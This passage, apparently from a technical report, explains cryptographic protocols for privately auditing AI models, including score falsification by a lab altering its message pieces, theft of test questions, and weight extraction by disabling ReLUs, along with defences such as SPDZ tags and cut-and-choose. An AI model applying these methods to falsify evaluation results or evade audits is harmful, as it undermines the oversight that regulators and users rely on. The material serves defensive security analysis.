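The argument works only if both sides calculate their messages as the protocol prescribes. Suppose the lab sends 64 instead of 63 as its part of x − b. Both sides then take the difference to be −2, and the formula gives 24 + 32 − 6 − 8 = 42, which is 7 × 6. The lab has changed the auditor's question from 5 to 6 without knowing the original question. In the ideal world, the lab can enter a different weight but can't alter the auditor's question, so nothing the simulator could send to the trusted party would reliably produce this result. The semi-honest definition doesn't rule out this attack because it covers only a lab that follows the protocol and sends 63.

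### Three ways to handle the non-linear steps

Suppose the next step is ReLU and the current value is −3, which is 98 on the clock, where the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative numbers. The lab holds the piece 30 and the auditor holds 68. They want new pieces that add up to 0, without either learning that the value was negative.

With oblivious transfer, the lab and the auditor can use a table. The lab picks a random number, 44, as its new piece. For each piece the auditor might hold, the lab adds that piece to its own piece, 30, applies ReLU, subtracts 44 and enters the result in the table. The auditor fetches entry 68, which is 0 − 44, or 57 on the clock. The new pieces are 44 and 57, which add up to 0. The lab doesn't learn which entry the auditor took, and the auditor sees only that one. Real systems use numbers of around 50 bits, which would make the table impossibly long, so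 they cut the numbers into short sections and combine the results with more transfers.

Garbled circuits, which date back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, let one side encrypt a calculation and the other side carry it out. The lab writes the step as a circuit of simple gates that work on bits. The circuit adds the two pieces, replaces a negative total with 0 and subtracts 44. For every wire, the lab picks two long random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For every gate, it makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits. In each row, it encrypts the correct output label with the two input labels as keys. It shuffles the rows and sends the tables to the auditor, with the labels for its own input.

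The auditor gets the labels for the bits of 68 through oblivious transfer, so the lab doesn't learn those bits. The auditor can then decrypt exactly one row of each table, which gives it a label for the next gate, but it can't tell whether that label means 0 or 1. The lab reveals what the labels mean only for the final wires, where the auditor reads 57.

Function secret sharing splits the calculation instead of the number. Before the run, a dealer picks two random masks, say 20 and 66, and defines a function that subtracts 20, applies ReLU and adds 66. The dealer splits this function into two keys, one for each side. Neither key reveals the function on its own, but the results the two sides compute with their keys always add up to the function's result.

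During the run, both sides see the masked value −3 + 20 = 17. The lab applies its key to 17 and gets, say, 30, and the auditor applies its own and gets 36. They exchange these numbers and add them to get 66. Neither knows the second mask, so neither can tell that the result is 0. The next step then takes 66 as its masked input.

This method needs fewer messages, but the two sides have to store a lot of keys. Sigma, the system built by Gupta and colleagues, uses functions that are 1 at one secret point and 0 everywhere else. For 50-bit numbers, a table of such a function would fill about 140 terabytes. By their formula, a key takes only about 725 bytes, but a network needs a great many of them. To process 128 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, applies a smooth variant of ReLU about 45 million times. It also performs 131,072 softmax operations,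 each of which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that such non-linear steps take more than 77% of the time in secure inference, although they are trivial in ordinary computing.

Some systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and shares for the rest. In the system built by Zhu and colleagues, the party with the question encrypts it, and the party with the model multiplies the encrypted question by the weights. To convert the result back to shares, the party with the model masks it, and the party with the question decrypts only the masked numbers. On three small language models, this system was on average 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as earlier ones of the same kind. It also assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

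### Why an auditor might accept the assumption

The strongest argument for a semi-honest protocol is that it prevents the misconduct that is hardest to detect, a lab secretly using questions it received in plain text. Under the protocol, the lab can keep every message it receives and still learn nothing about the questions. The same protection applies if a curious employee looks through the records or a hacker steals one side's copy.

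The lab would have to run altered software to get more than this. Its engineers would have to write the software and somebody would have to approve it, and any of them could later reveal it. An established company could lose customers, investors and contracts if it were caught, and the audit agreement can make tampering a breach with heavy penalties. How much these risks deter a lab in practice is an empirical question.

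The lab may also prefer not to see the questions. Gupta and colleagues note that companies offering AI models may be wary of handling users' data in readable form because they could be liable after a breach. An audited lab has a similar reason for caution, since it cannot easily prove that it didn't train on questions it has seen. If it never saw them, it has a good answer to anyone who suspects that it trained on them to raise its score.

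Both sides can also inspect the software. The code is public for Sigma and for TRUCE, the private testing system built by Rajore and colleagues. The lab and the auditor can agree on a version, build it from the source and compare fingerprints of their builds. The auditor can also send an engineer to watch the installation. These steps make careless departures from the protocol unlikely and deliberate ones harder, although the lab still controls its computer after the engineer leaves. Trusted hardware is one way to check what runs there.

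These arguments give better evidence that the secrets are safe than that the score is right. A lab that is merely curious has little reason to tamper, while one that expects to fail has a strong reason, and concern for its reputation deters it only if someone might find out. The assumption therefore suits companies comparing their models on each other's private tests better than it suits a regulator dealing with a reluctant company.

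The auditor needs even a reluctant lab to run its half of the protocol, though, whichever security definition they choose. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

### TRUCE and a test that takes 17 hours

TRUCE comes from Microsoft Research and offers five arrangements, which differ in whom the participants have to trust:

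- The lab runs the model and sees the questions, so the test's owner has to trust the lab.
- The test's owner runs the model on its own computer, which works for models with public weights. Others have to trust the owner to report the score correctly.
- A third party receives both the model and the questions and runs the test.
- A sealed processor receives both and runs the test, so the participants have to trust the hardware.
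- The two sides run a secure computation with EzPC, a set of tools that includes Sigma.

With EzPC, neither side has to hand its secrets to anyone, but Rajore and colleagues say that the most efficient systems, including EzPC, assume that participants faithfully run the code they receive. The platform handles requests, issues a new certificate for each evaluation so that the two computers can identify each other, and publishes the score on a leaderboard. Both owners have to agree before a test starts.

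TRUCE also suggests a way to check the quality of a secret test. An outside reviewer picks 100 questions at random and inspects only those. If fewer than 95% of the test's questions are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is less than 0.6%. This gives a lab some protection against a bad test, provided the test's owner shows the reviewer the same questions it later uses.

For the secure computation, Rajore and colleagues connected two rented machines, each with an Nvidia H100 processor, over a very fast link of 24 gigabits per second. For the language models, they ran ten samples of 100 tokens each and took the average time. The total times and the traffic per question below follow from their figures:

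| Model and test | Questions | Seconds per question in the clear | Seconds per question with EzPC | Total time with EzPC | Traffic per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.329 | 55 minutes | 0.3 GB |
| BERT-base, SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 1.322 | 40 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 12.157 | 16.9 hours | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B, Lambada | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 12.269 | 17.6 hours | 38.6 GB |

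VGG16 classifies images, and the others are language models. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the next word of a passage. Llama2-7B would finish the test in about four and a half minutes in the clear, so the secure computation takes about 230 times as long. That is slow but bearable for an annual audit. A sealed processor would add only about 1% to the time in the clear.

The traffic is a bigger obstacle. The two machines would exchange about 199,000 GB during the Lambada test. This would take at least nine days over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second, even if the data flowed equally in both directions. Gupta and colleagues report that Sigma needs only 12 GB per question for the same model, so the traffic seems to depend heavily on the set-up or on what the researchers count.

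Neither figure includes the keys for function secret sharing. Das and colleagues put these at 255 GB per question for a model of this size, and the two sides cannot use a key twice, so the whole test would need about 1.3 million GB. A dealer would need about 85 seconds to send the keys for one question over the link that Rajore and colleagues used, seven times as long as the model needs to answer the question.

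### Where performance stands in 2026

Semi-honest systems have become faster since TRUCE, but the models they can run have not become much larger. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaces Sigma's separate methods for non-linear steps with a single general one. On two newer graphics processors, it runs the small language model BERT-base on 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds, against 1.61 for Sigma on the same machines. A 7-billion-weight LLaMA model takes 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens, against 10.9 for Sigma, and needs 134 GB of keys, which take about five seconds to generate. *FuseFSS* treats the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise, so an audit with secret weights could need more computing resources.

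Das and colleagues trace the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection each year. It grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues ran Llama2-13B in 38 seconds. It then stopped growing, while the largest public models passed a trillion weights. Two later systems ran larger models, but one model uses only about 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion weights for each token, and the other, with 70 billion weights, was only partly encrypted.

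To estimate the cost of larger models, Das and colleagues extended the published measurements of four systems. They include PUMA, which splits the data among three parties and assumes that they don't collude, BumbleBee, which combines shares with homomorphic encryption, and NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption alone. The times are for one token of output:

| System | Measured at 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected at 70 billion | Projected at 405 billion |
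|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, without preparing keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 questions at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |

These rows can't be ranked fairly, because the systems use different hardware and their figures include different overheads. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable published results, in which one team had rebuilt the other's system. Still, even the shortest projected time is thousands of times longer than the tens of milliseconds per token that ordinary computing takes for a 70-billion-weight model.

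How much this matters for an audit depends on the length of the answers. A test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers, such as multiple choice, would take about 32 hours on a 70-billion-weight model at Sigma's projected speed. If each answer had 200 tokens and each token took as long as the first, the test would take about 266 days. The questions are independent, so a hundred pairs of machines could finish in less than three days, but they would still exchange more than 11 million GB and use up about 280 million GB of keys. Newer systems that save intermediate results between tokens should reduce these requirements. For now, an auditor who wants to know whether a large model refuses dangerous requests would do well to design a test that needs only the first few words of each answer.

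The most impressive speeds come from changing the model to suit the protocol. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in a privacy competition, a system that takes less than 10 milliseconds to predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. Its designers built a small model with public weights and kept nearly all the slow steps away from the secret drug data. Zhang and colleagues nearly halved the running time by sending easy questions to smaller models. An auditor cannot use either method, because it has to test the model the lab already has.

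Smaller changes are more common and easier to overlook. Das and colleagues found that only seven of the 62 systems calculate exactly what the original model would, while 40 use approximations and 14 change the model's design. The effect on a score can be slight. With Sigma, Llama2-7B got 69.92% on Lambada instead of 70.17%, a difference of about 13 questions out of 5,153. But a lab and an auditor who agree on a pass mark should measure this difference on public questions beforehand, so that neither can blame the approximation for a result it doesn't like.

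## What fails when the lab or the auditor departs from a semi-honest protocol

If both sides run the agreed software, a semi-honest protocol guarantees that the score is correct, that the lab doesn't learn the questions, and that the auditor doesn't learn the weights. A party that alters its software can break any of these guarantees, though some are much harder to break than others.

### Turning 35 into 40

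Multiplying 7 by 5 left the lab with the piece 16 and the auditor with 19. Suppose the auditor is due to learn this product, so the lab has to send its piece. The lab sends 21, and the auditor adds 19 and gets 40 instead of 35. The auditor would have accepted any number, because it didn't know the product beforehand and its own piece fits any total from 0 to 100.

The lab can shift a score in the same way, as when it turned 870 correct answers into 950 by adding 80 to its piece of the count. It doesn't need to know the questions or the true count, though without the count it runs a small risk of adding too much. If the model had answered 940 of the 1,000 questions correctly, adding 80 would have given the auditor an impossible count of 1,020. But a lab that has tried its model on similar public tests can choose a safe number to add.

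A calculation can be treated as a circuit whose wires carry numbers from one addition or multiplication to the next. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2015) shows that in simple secret-sharing protocols designed for semi-honest parties, whatever a cheating party does has the same effect as adding numbers of its choice to some of the wires, without seeing what the wires carry. When the lab sent 64 instead of 63 in the earlier example, it added 1 to the wire carrying the auditor's question into the multiplication. When it sends 21 instead of 16, it adds 5 to the wire carrying the product out. Because the attack has such a simple form, Genkin and colleagues can also redesign the circuit to detect it.

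Some of these additions gain the lab nothing it couldn't have had in the ideal world. Neural networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to each sum, and the lab enters the biases along with its other weights. Adding 5 to such a sum has the same effect as entering a bias that is 5 higher. Adding 80 to the count is different, because the lab may not have any weights that would answer 950 questions correctly.

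None of this contradicts the security proof, which covers only runs in which both sides follow the protocol. The proof would be wrong only if such a run gave an incorrect score or leaked a secret.

Designers often state that their systems are secure only against semi-honest parties. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), which describes a system for running image-recognition networks on secret inputs, acknowledges that it "only considers semi-honest adversaries", like all earlier two-party work of its kind, and leaves malicious ones to future work. An auditor who reads that a system is "provably secure" should therefore check which definition of security the proof uses.

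### Reading the questions while returning correct answers

If a cheating lab could only add numbers to wires, the questions would stay secret, because the lab gets no output in this audit and would never see the effect of its additions. But for two-party protocols, Genkin and colleagues' result assumes ideal building blocks, such as an oblivious transfer that works as if a trusted party performed it. Many real systems use oblivious transfers or garbled circuits that are secure only if certain parties follow the instructions.

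*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a system for running a committed model on secret inputs, discusses the semi-honest systems ABY, Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah. In each, a server holds the model and a client holds the input, so in an audit the lab would be the server and the auditor the client. The paper argues that in all four systems, a server that departs from the protocol can learn the client's inputs or intermediate values and still deliver the correct answer.

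ABY and Delphi use garbled circuits, built by the server, for the non-linear steps. The client works through tables of encrypted labels and can't see what they compute. This protects the server's secrets, but it also prevents the client from checking that the server built the agreed circuit. A dishonest server can instead build one that returns a value without the random mask that should have hidden it.

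CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah rely on oblivious transfer instead. In the version described earlier, the receiver prepares two values and is supposed not to know the number behind one of them. The sender cannot check this, so a receiver that does know the number can read both of the sender's secrets undetected. Chen and colleagues show the same weakness in a version based on discrete logarithms, and point out that the server acts as the receiver in a step that both systems use.

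The semi-honest proof doesn't cover either case, because its simulator reproduces only what a server sees when it follows the protocol. If the server sends a different circuit, it gets different replies, which can contain information about the client's input.

A lab could learn a great deal about the question from an intermediate value early in the network, because it knows the weights that produced that value. A lab that can read the questions can train on them before the next audit, and it may also be able to cheat in the current one. In the garbled-circuit attack, the server calculates the answer itself and arranges for the client to receive it. Chen and colleagues have the server return the correct answer so that nobody notices the theft, but it could instead return the answer of a better-behaved model. This would be impossible in the ideal world, where the lab has to choose its weights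 first.

Chen and colleagues support their argument with two worked counterexamples rather than an experiment on all four systems. The counterexamples are convincing because they follow directly from the protocols' steps. Designers can fix the second weakness by using an oblivious transfer that is secure against malicious parties. The first is harder to fix. Garbled circuits protect against a cheating evaluator but not a cheating builder, so the auditor might insist on building the circuits itself, but the lab would then have to trust the auditor not to build circuits that reveal the weights.

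The analysis does not cover Sigma, the system that TRUCE uses for private tests. In Sigma, a dealer prepares the keys for the non-linear steps, so the lab has no circuit to build. The lab can still alter the numbers it sends. If the two sides replace the dealer with a semi-honest protocol of their own, they again rely on each other to prepare the keys honestly.

### Why spot checks don't help

An auditor might try to catch a dishonest lab by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a full scheme. The client, here the auditor, makes B copies of each of its R questions, adds T public questions with known answers, shuffles everything and runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol. It accepts the results only if the model answers enough of the public questions correctly and gives the same answer to all copies of each question.

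To falsify the answer to one question without detection, the server has to change exactly the B copies of that question and nothing else. If it can't tell the inputs apart, its chance of success is

R / C(RB + T, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 1,000 questions, three copies of each and 100 public questions, the chance is about one in five million. Falsifying more answers only makes success less likely, provided T is at least B. The client pays for this protection by running the protocol 3.1 times per question. Dong and colleagues report that their system is still about 48 times as fast as an earlier one that was secure against malicious parties.

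Chen and colleagues object that a server can always pass checks on its answers by returning correct ones while it steals the inputs. Comparing answers therefore can't show the auditor whether the lab has read the questions.

Their objection also affects the one-in-five-million figure, which depends on the server being unable to tell the inputs apart. A server that can read the inputs can recognise the public questions and the copies, answer the public questions honestly, and falsify every copy of another question in the same way. The scheme may therefore protect neither the score nor the questions. To prove that a malicious server learns nothing, Dong and colleagues reuse the simulator of the underlying semi-honest protocol, but that simulator covers only a server that follows the instructions.

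If an audit is meant to reveal only a score, spot checks would also make the lab reveal more about its model, because the auditor would need to see individual results to compare the copies.

### An auditor who switches off the ReLUs

The auditor can cheat too, and it has an advantage over the lab. It receives the output, so it can learn something just by adding numbers to the values on the wires. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra et al., 2021) used this attack to extract neural network weights from semi-honest protocols.

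The attack exploits how ReLU treats positive and negative numbers. Suppose the current value is −3. ReLU would normally replace it with 0, erasing the difference between −3 and, say, −20. A cheating client can prevent this by adding 40 to its piece before the step. The value becomes 37, which ReLU passes on unchanged because it is positive. The client then subtracts 40 from its piece of the result, so the network continues with −3, as if the ReLU weren't there. The client can do this without knowing the value, as long as it adds enough to make the value positive.

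Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain in their conference slides for *Muse* that the non-linear steps make a network hard to copy. Without them, the network would be a linear system, and the client could treat the answers as equations and solve them for the weights. The semi-honest proof doesn't rule out this attack because it assumes that the client enters into each step the same piece it received from the previous one. These protocols don't check whether it did.

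The slides list six protocols of the type under attack: CrypTFlow2, Delphi, Gazelle, SecureML, MiniONN and EzPC. TRUCE also uses EzPC, but with Sigma, which came later. The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack known at the time. In a black-box attack, the client sees only the model's answers, not the intermediate steps. The new attack also recovered the weights exactly rather than approximately, and it worked on networks 100 times as deep, with 60 times as many weights. The number of queries grew with the number of weights but not the number of layers.

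Black-box attacks have improved since 2021. They often look for inputs at which a single ReLU switches between returning 0 and passing on the number it receives. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) studied clients who see only the model's chosen label, not its probabilities. They found that these switches become exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper, and proposed using interactions between layers to overcome this. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the efficient black-box attacks still require high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and small or simple networks. Access to the steps of a semi-honest protocol would therefore still considerably help someone who wanted to copy a larger model.

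The figures from *Muse* do not transfer directly to an audit. Its clients received the model's predictions, while this auditor receives only a score, which gives it far fewer equations per run. But a cheating auditor could obtain a score from a network in which some ReLUs pass their input on unchanged, which it could not do in the ideal world with any choice of questions. The attack may also work less well on language models, because no shift can make their softmax step pass its input on unchanged.

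### Protection against the client alone

In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl and colleagues also present a defence, a system of the same name. It extends Delphi with authentication tags so that the server can detect whether the client has altered its pieces. Muse prepares most of its cryptography before the client's question arrives, and then takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as its semi-honest equivalent. The overhead is much larger during preparation, which requires about 20 times as much communication as Delphi's, according to the slides. The code isn't ready for real use because several components needed for full security are incomplete, according to mc2-project's *Muse* page, where it is published.

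Muse protects against malicious clients but assumes that the server is semi-honest. This makes sense for a company that sells predictions to the public, because the company runs one server and has a reputation to lose, while its clients are numerous, can stay anonymous and have varied motives. In an audit, by contrast, the client is a known firm under contract, and the server belongs to the developer, whose model may fail the test. Muse would protect the developer's weights from the auditor but would not protect the auditor from a false score.

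Later work has mostly made this one-sided protection cheaper:

- Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC*, reduced communication by a factor of 23 to 29 compared with Muse and made the system up to 11.4 times as fast. Most of the improvement came from a new method for non-linear steps.
- Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC 2.0*, made SIMC 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast again by moving part of the ReLU calculation out of the garbled circuit and speeding up the linear steps.
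- Fang, Zheng and Gu, in *CRISP* (2026), replaced the garbled circuits with function secret sharing. They report up to 94% less communication than SIMC and up to 43% less waiting time.

All three still assume a semi-honest server. Conan assumes the opposite, a malicious server and a semi-honest client. If the lab and the auditor might both cheat, neither approach is enough.

Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC can leak the model when engineers combine it with certain speed-ups for garbled circuits. One speed-up lets the client reuse a circuit for several inputs, and the client may then be able to work out what goes into and comes out of the non-linear steps. With enough of these input-output pairs, it can calculate a layer's weights by linear regression. On one layer of a seven-layer image network, the recovered weights had a mean squared error below 0.0001. SIMC's security proof covers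 only the basic protocol, so an engineer who adds a speed-up in good faith can unknowingly remove the protection.

A client can carry out some attacks without departing from the protocol. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, looked for small changes to an image that make the model misclassify it, and needed three to eight times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks. Since the client only chooses its inputs, the attack is also possible in the ideal world. Their defence adds random noise inside the network and to its output. An audited lab could hardly use it, because the auditor would then be measuring the noise along with the model.

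Hiring a third party to do the calculation under encryption does not by itself avoid the problem. *SONNI* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which the third party's server can leak the model's weights without detection if it departs even slightly from the protocol.

### How far the defenders' reply goes

Defenders of the semi-honest assumption reply that nobody sends 21 instead of 16 by accident. Someone has to alter the software, and others are likely to find out. *CryptoSPN* (2020), which presents a private-inference system for a simpler kind of model, considers it reasonable to trust the server because reputable providers are "confined by regulations and potential audits" and would harm their reputation if caught. This is a fair argument for a company that sells predictions. But if the protocol is itself the audit, the argument is circular unless the lab also has to fear some other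 inspection.

Xue and colleagues add that providers' strict access control and physical security make it hard to tamper with a server. These measures can stop an intruder or a single employee from changing the software, but not the company itself, because the company decides who gets access.

The reply is also stronger for some kinds of cheating than for others. A lab that wants to read the questions without being noticed has to change how it builds circuits or prepares transfers, store what it learns and, in some systems, work out the answers it will return. Training on the questions would involve still more people. A lab that wants to shift the score only has to add a number to the last message, which one engineer could do and later undo.

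Even if an employee reports the fraud, someone has to prove it. The auditor's records contain the 21 but nothing to show that it should have been 16. A dealer's records could help, because in the multiplication example the lab's correct piece can be calculated from the pieces of the triple that the dealer gave it and the two differences that both sides revealed.

If the dealer kept the lab's three pieces, it could give them to an independent checker, who would discover the false message without learning the weight or the question. But the auditor could work out the weight if the checker shared those pieces, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on who keeps these records and who may see them. If the lab and the auditor prepare the triples themselves, no dealer has a record, and the lab could alter its own records as well as its messages.

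A cheating auditor is easier to guard against than a cheating lab. An auditing firm that stole a model could lose its whole business, and it can't hide among thousands of anonymous clients. Copying a large model would also take a great many queries, and the lab can count them and refuse to run more than the two sides agreed on, whatever software the auditor uses.

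## The case for protocols that hold against cheating

A lab can send 21 instead of 16 without being caught because the auditor has nothing to check the number against. Protocols that are secure against malicious parties give the auditor something to check it against, such as a proof, a check value, extra copies of the calculation or a second sender, so the auditor no longer has to rely on the lab's reputation. Both sides have to do more work, though, and in the fastest systems they also have to trust a third organisation.

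### Proving that every message is right

In 1987, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to turn any semi-honest protocol into one that withstands malicious parties. Cryptographers call such a recipe a compiler. The lab has to do the following, and the auditor does the same with its questions:

1. The lab commits to its weights.
2. The lab commits to a random string, and the auditor then sends it another one. The lab has to take all its random numbers from the sum of the two. The auditor does not know these numbers, and the lab could not choose them.
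3. The two sides run the semi-honest protocol. With every message, the lab sends a zero-knowledge proof that the protocol prescribes exactly this message, given the committed weights, the agreed random numbers and the messages so far.

In the multiplication of 7 by 5, the lab had to send 17 − 55 = −38, which is 63 on the clock with 101 positions. If it sends 64 instead, it has to prove a false statement, and soundness makes it extremely unlikely that the proof will be accepted.

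The second step prevents cheating that proofs alone would allow. For example, to cheat in an oblivious transfer, the receiver has to know the number that produces a value it should have drawn at random. It can't arrange this if the other side supplies half of the draw after the receiver has committed to its own half.

A cheating lab can then only enter different weights at the start or stop early, as in the ideal world. Malicious security is therefore possible for any calculation. But the compiler needs a proof for every message, and a single question to a 7-billion-weight model takes tens of millions of non-linear steps. Practical systems instead use less demanding checks that suit the particular protocol.

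### A tag that the lab can't forge

SPDZ, a family of protocols named after its inventors, attaches an authentication tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key. The lab and the auditor each hold a piece of the key, and neither knows the whole. If the key is 10, the product 35 has the tag 350, which is 47 on the clock.

| Number | Lab's piece | Auditor's piece | Total on the clock |
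|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Key | 73 | 38 | 10 |
| Tag | 90 | 58 | 47 |

When the two sides reveal the product, each multiplies the revealed number by its piece of the key and subtracts the result from its piece of the tag. If the number is 35, the lab gets 60 and the auditor gets 41, which add up to 0 on the clock, so the number passes.

If the lab sends 21 instead of 16, the revealed number is 40. The lab's check number is now 99 and the auditor's is 53, and they add up to 51 instead of 0. To hide the change, the lab has to add 50 to its check number, because it raised the product by 5 and the key is 10. But the lab knows only its own piece of the key, 73, which leaves every key from 0 to 100 equally likely, so it has one chance in 101 of guessing the right amount to add.

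The two sides commit to their check numbers before revealing them. Otherwise, the lab could wait for the auditor's 53 and answer 48.

Real systems use much larger clocks. The chance of guessing correctly is one in the number of positions, or about one in 18 quintillion when that number is a prime close to 2⁶⁴. A wrong guess ends the run, so the lab can't keep trying. But the wrong guess still rules out one possible key, and MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes*, a list of repairs to a popular software framework for secure computation, warns against reusing a key after a failed check.

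The tags also protect the intermediate steps. The tags of two numbers add up to the tag of their sum, and if multiplication triples carry tags too, the two sides can use them to calculate the tag of a product. A side that changes a value would have to shift its tag to match, but neither side can calculate the shift because neither knows the key. A lab that sends 64 instead of 63 raises the auditor's question by 1, so it would have to shift the tag by 10. An auditor who adds 40 to a value to switch off a ReLU would have to shift its tag by 400, which is 97 on the clock.

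The lab enters its weights using shared random numbers that already carry tags. To enter a weight of 7, for example, it privately learns that one of these numbers is 90 and announces 7 − 90, which is 18 on the clock. The two sides add 18 to the shared 90 and now hold a shared 7 with a valid tag. This also simplifies the security proof. The simulator takes the role of whoever prepared the random numbers, so it has the 90 and can compute the lab's weight from the announcement without rewinding. A lab that announces a different number enters a different weight, and tags do not prevent this input substitution.

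Tags work less well on clocks whose size is a power of two, where computers do arithmetic fastest. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, point out that using the tags unchanged on such a clock lets a cheat succeed half the time. For example, if the lab shifts a number by 8 on a clock with 16 positions, the tag has to shift by 8 times the key. That is 0 if the key is even and 8 if it is odd, so the lab only has to guess between two possibilities. The solution is to calculate with extra bits. In Wang and colleagues' version, 40 extra bits reduce the chance of successful cheating to at most about one in 17 billion.

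Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues, in *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness*, note that SPDZ stays secure even if all participants but one are corrupt. This suits a two-party audit, because the lab and the auditor each need to trust only themselves. But any participant can stop the protocol, and the others get no result.

Most of the work is in the preparation, when the two sides produce tagged triples with homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer and check that each third number is the product of the other two. Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, compare the traffic once the triples are ready. In total, n semi-honest parties send 4n numbers per multiplication, while some earlier protocols for malicious parties need at least 10n. For a lab and an auditor, that is 8 numbers compared with at least 20. Li and Song aim to remove this difference.

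### Opening some of the circuits

Garbled circuits need a different check, because the auditor evaluates encrypted tables and cannot see what they compute. In a method called cut-and-choose, the lab builds many garbled versions of the same circuit. The auditor picks some at random, and the lab reveals all the labels for those circuits so the auditor can check them. If all the checked circuits are correct, the auditor evaluates the rest and accepts the majority answer.

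Suppose the lab builds 41 circuits and the auditor opens 20. To get a false answer accepted, the lab needs at least 11 of the 21 unopened circuits to be corrupt and none of the opened ones to be. The chance of this is at most about one in 9,000.

When two circuits disagree, the auditor has to take the majority answer and keep quiet. This protects against a selective-failure attack, in which the lab builds one circuit that gives a wrong answer only if the question has a certain property. If the auditor then stopped or complained, the lab would learn that the question had that property.

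In a later refinement, if the circuits' outputs disagree, the evaluator can recover the builder's secret input and calculate the answer itself. The lab, as the builder, can then cheat successfully only if every circuit the auditor opens is correct and every circuit the auditor evaluates is wrong. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to open or evaluate each of 40 circuits, the chance of this is about one in a trillion. But the lab's secret input is the model's weights. The lab would probably refuse a protocol that reveals them when it cheats, since a software fault could also reveal them.

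The other drawback is that 40 circuits take about 40 times as much work as one. Opening one of two circuits would take less work but would catch a cheat only half the time. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin call this kind of weaker guarantee covert security in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*. Wang, Ranellucci and Katz avoid the copies in *Global-Scale Secure Multiparty Computation*. The parties in their protocol first prepare authenticated random values, then use them to build a single garbled circuit together. The protocol stays secure for an honest party even if all the others are malicious.

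### Adding servers that check one another

Another approach is to spread the calculation over three or four servers and assume that most of them are honest. Suppose the lab splits the weight 7 into three pieces, 60, 30 and 18, which add up to 108, or 7 on the clock. It gives each server two of them:

| Server | Pieces it holds | Piece it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 and 30 | 18 |
| B | 30 and 18 | 60 |
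| C | 18 and 60 | 30 |

No server can work out the weight alone, because the piece it lacks could be any number. But each piece is on two servers, so if B needs the 60, A can send it and C can send a fingerprint of it. If A sends 65 instead, it won't match C's fingerprint.

This arrangement also makes multiplication efficient. To multiply a weight by a question, the servers have to multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other. For any two pieces, some server holds both, so the servers can do all nine multiplications without triples or oblivious transfer. They only have to exchange and check the results.

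In an audit, the lab could run server A and the auditor server B, but they would have to agree on who runs server C, perhaps a government institute, a university or a second auditing firm. This operator gets neither the weights nor the questions, but both sides depend on it. If it colludes with the lab, together they hold all three pieces of every question. They can also send the auditor matching false messages and so make it accept any score they choose.

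If the operator of C colludes with the auditor instead, the two can reconstruct the weights. The lab might never find out, because they can follow the protocol exactly and combine their records afterwards. A hacker who breaks into two of the servers can do the same. A lab mainly worried about theft may therefore be worse off with three servers than with a slower protocol in which it needs to trust only itself.

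The three servers could all belong to outsiders, with the lab and the auditor only supplying pieces. A dishonest lab would then have to persuade two operators to collude instead of one. But the lab would no longer control any of the servers, so two outsiders could steal its model without the auditor's help. Adding a fourth server doesn't solve this, because in the four-server protocol Fantastic Four each server holds three of the four pieces, so any two together hold all of them. The fourth server makes checking easier but adds another organisation that might collude.

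Wang, Chang and colleagues use a different kind of outsider, a helper that prepares random material and holds the results back until all checks have passed. Either everyone gets the result or nobody does, which SPDZ alone can't guarantee. Their system ran image-recognition networks 1.3 to 6.8 times as fast as earlier systems that don't assume an honest majority. But the helper must follow the protocol and not collude with anyone. It knows the random mask on every number, and the other parties know the masked numbers, so if the helper shared its masks with the auditor, the auditor could recover the weights. The system also replaces ReLU with polynomials and retrains the network, so it can't test a lab's model without changing it.

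### Letting an outsider check the result

The checks so far convince the participants but not a regulator, who may suspect that the lab and the auditor agreed on a good score. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) presents a protocol whose result anyone can check, even if every party in the computation was corrupt.

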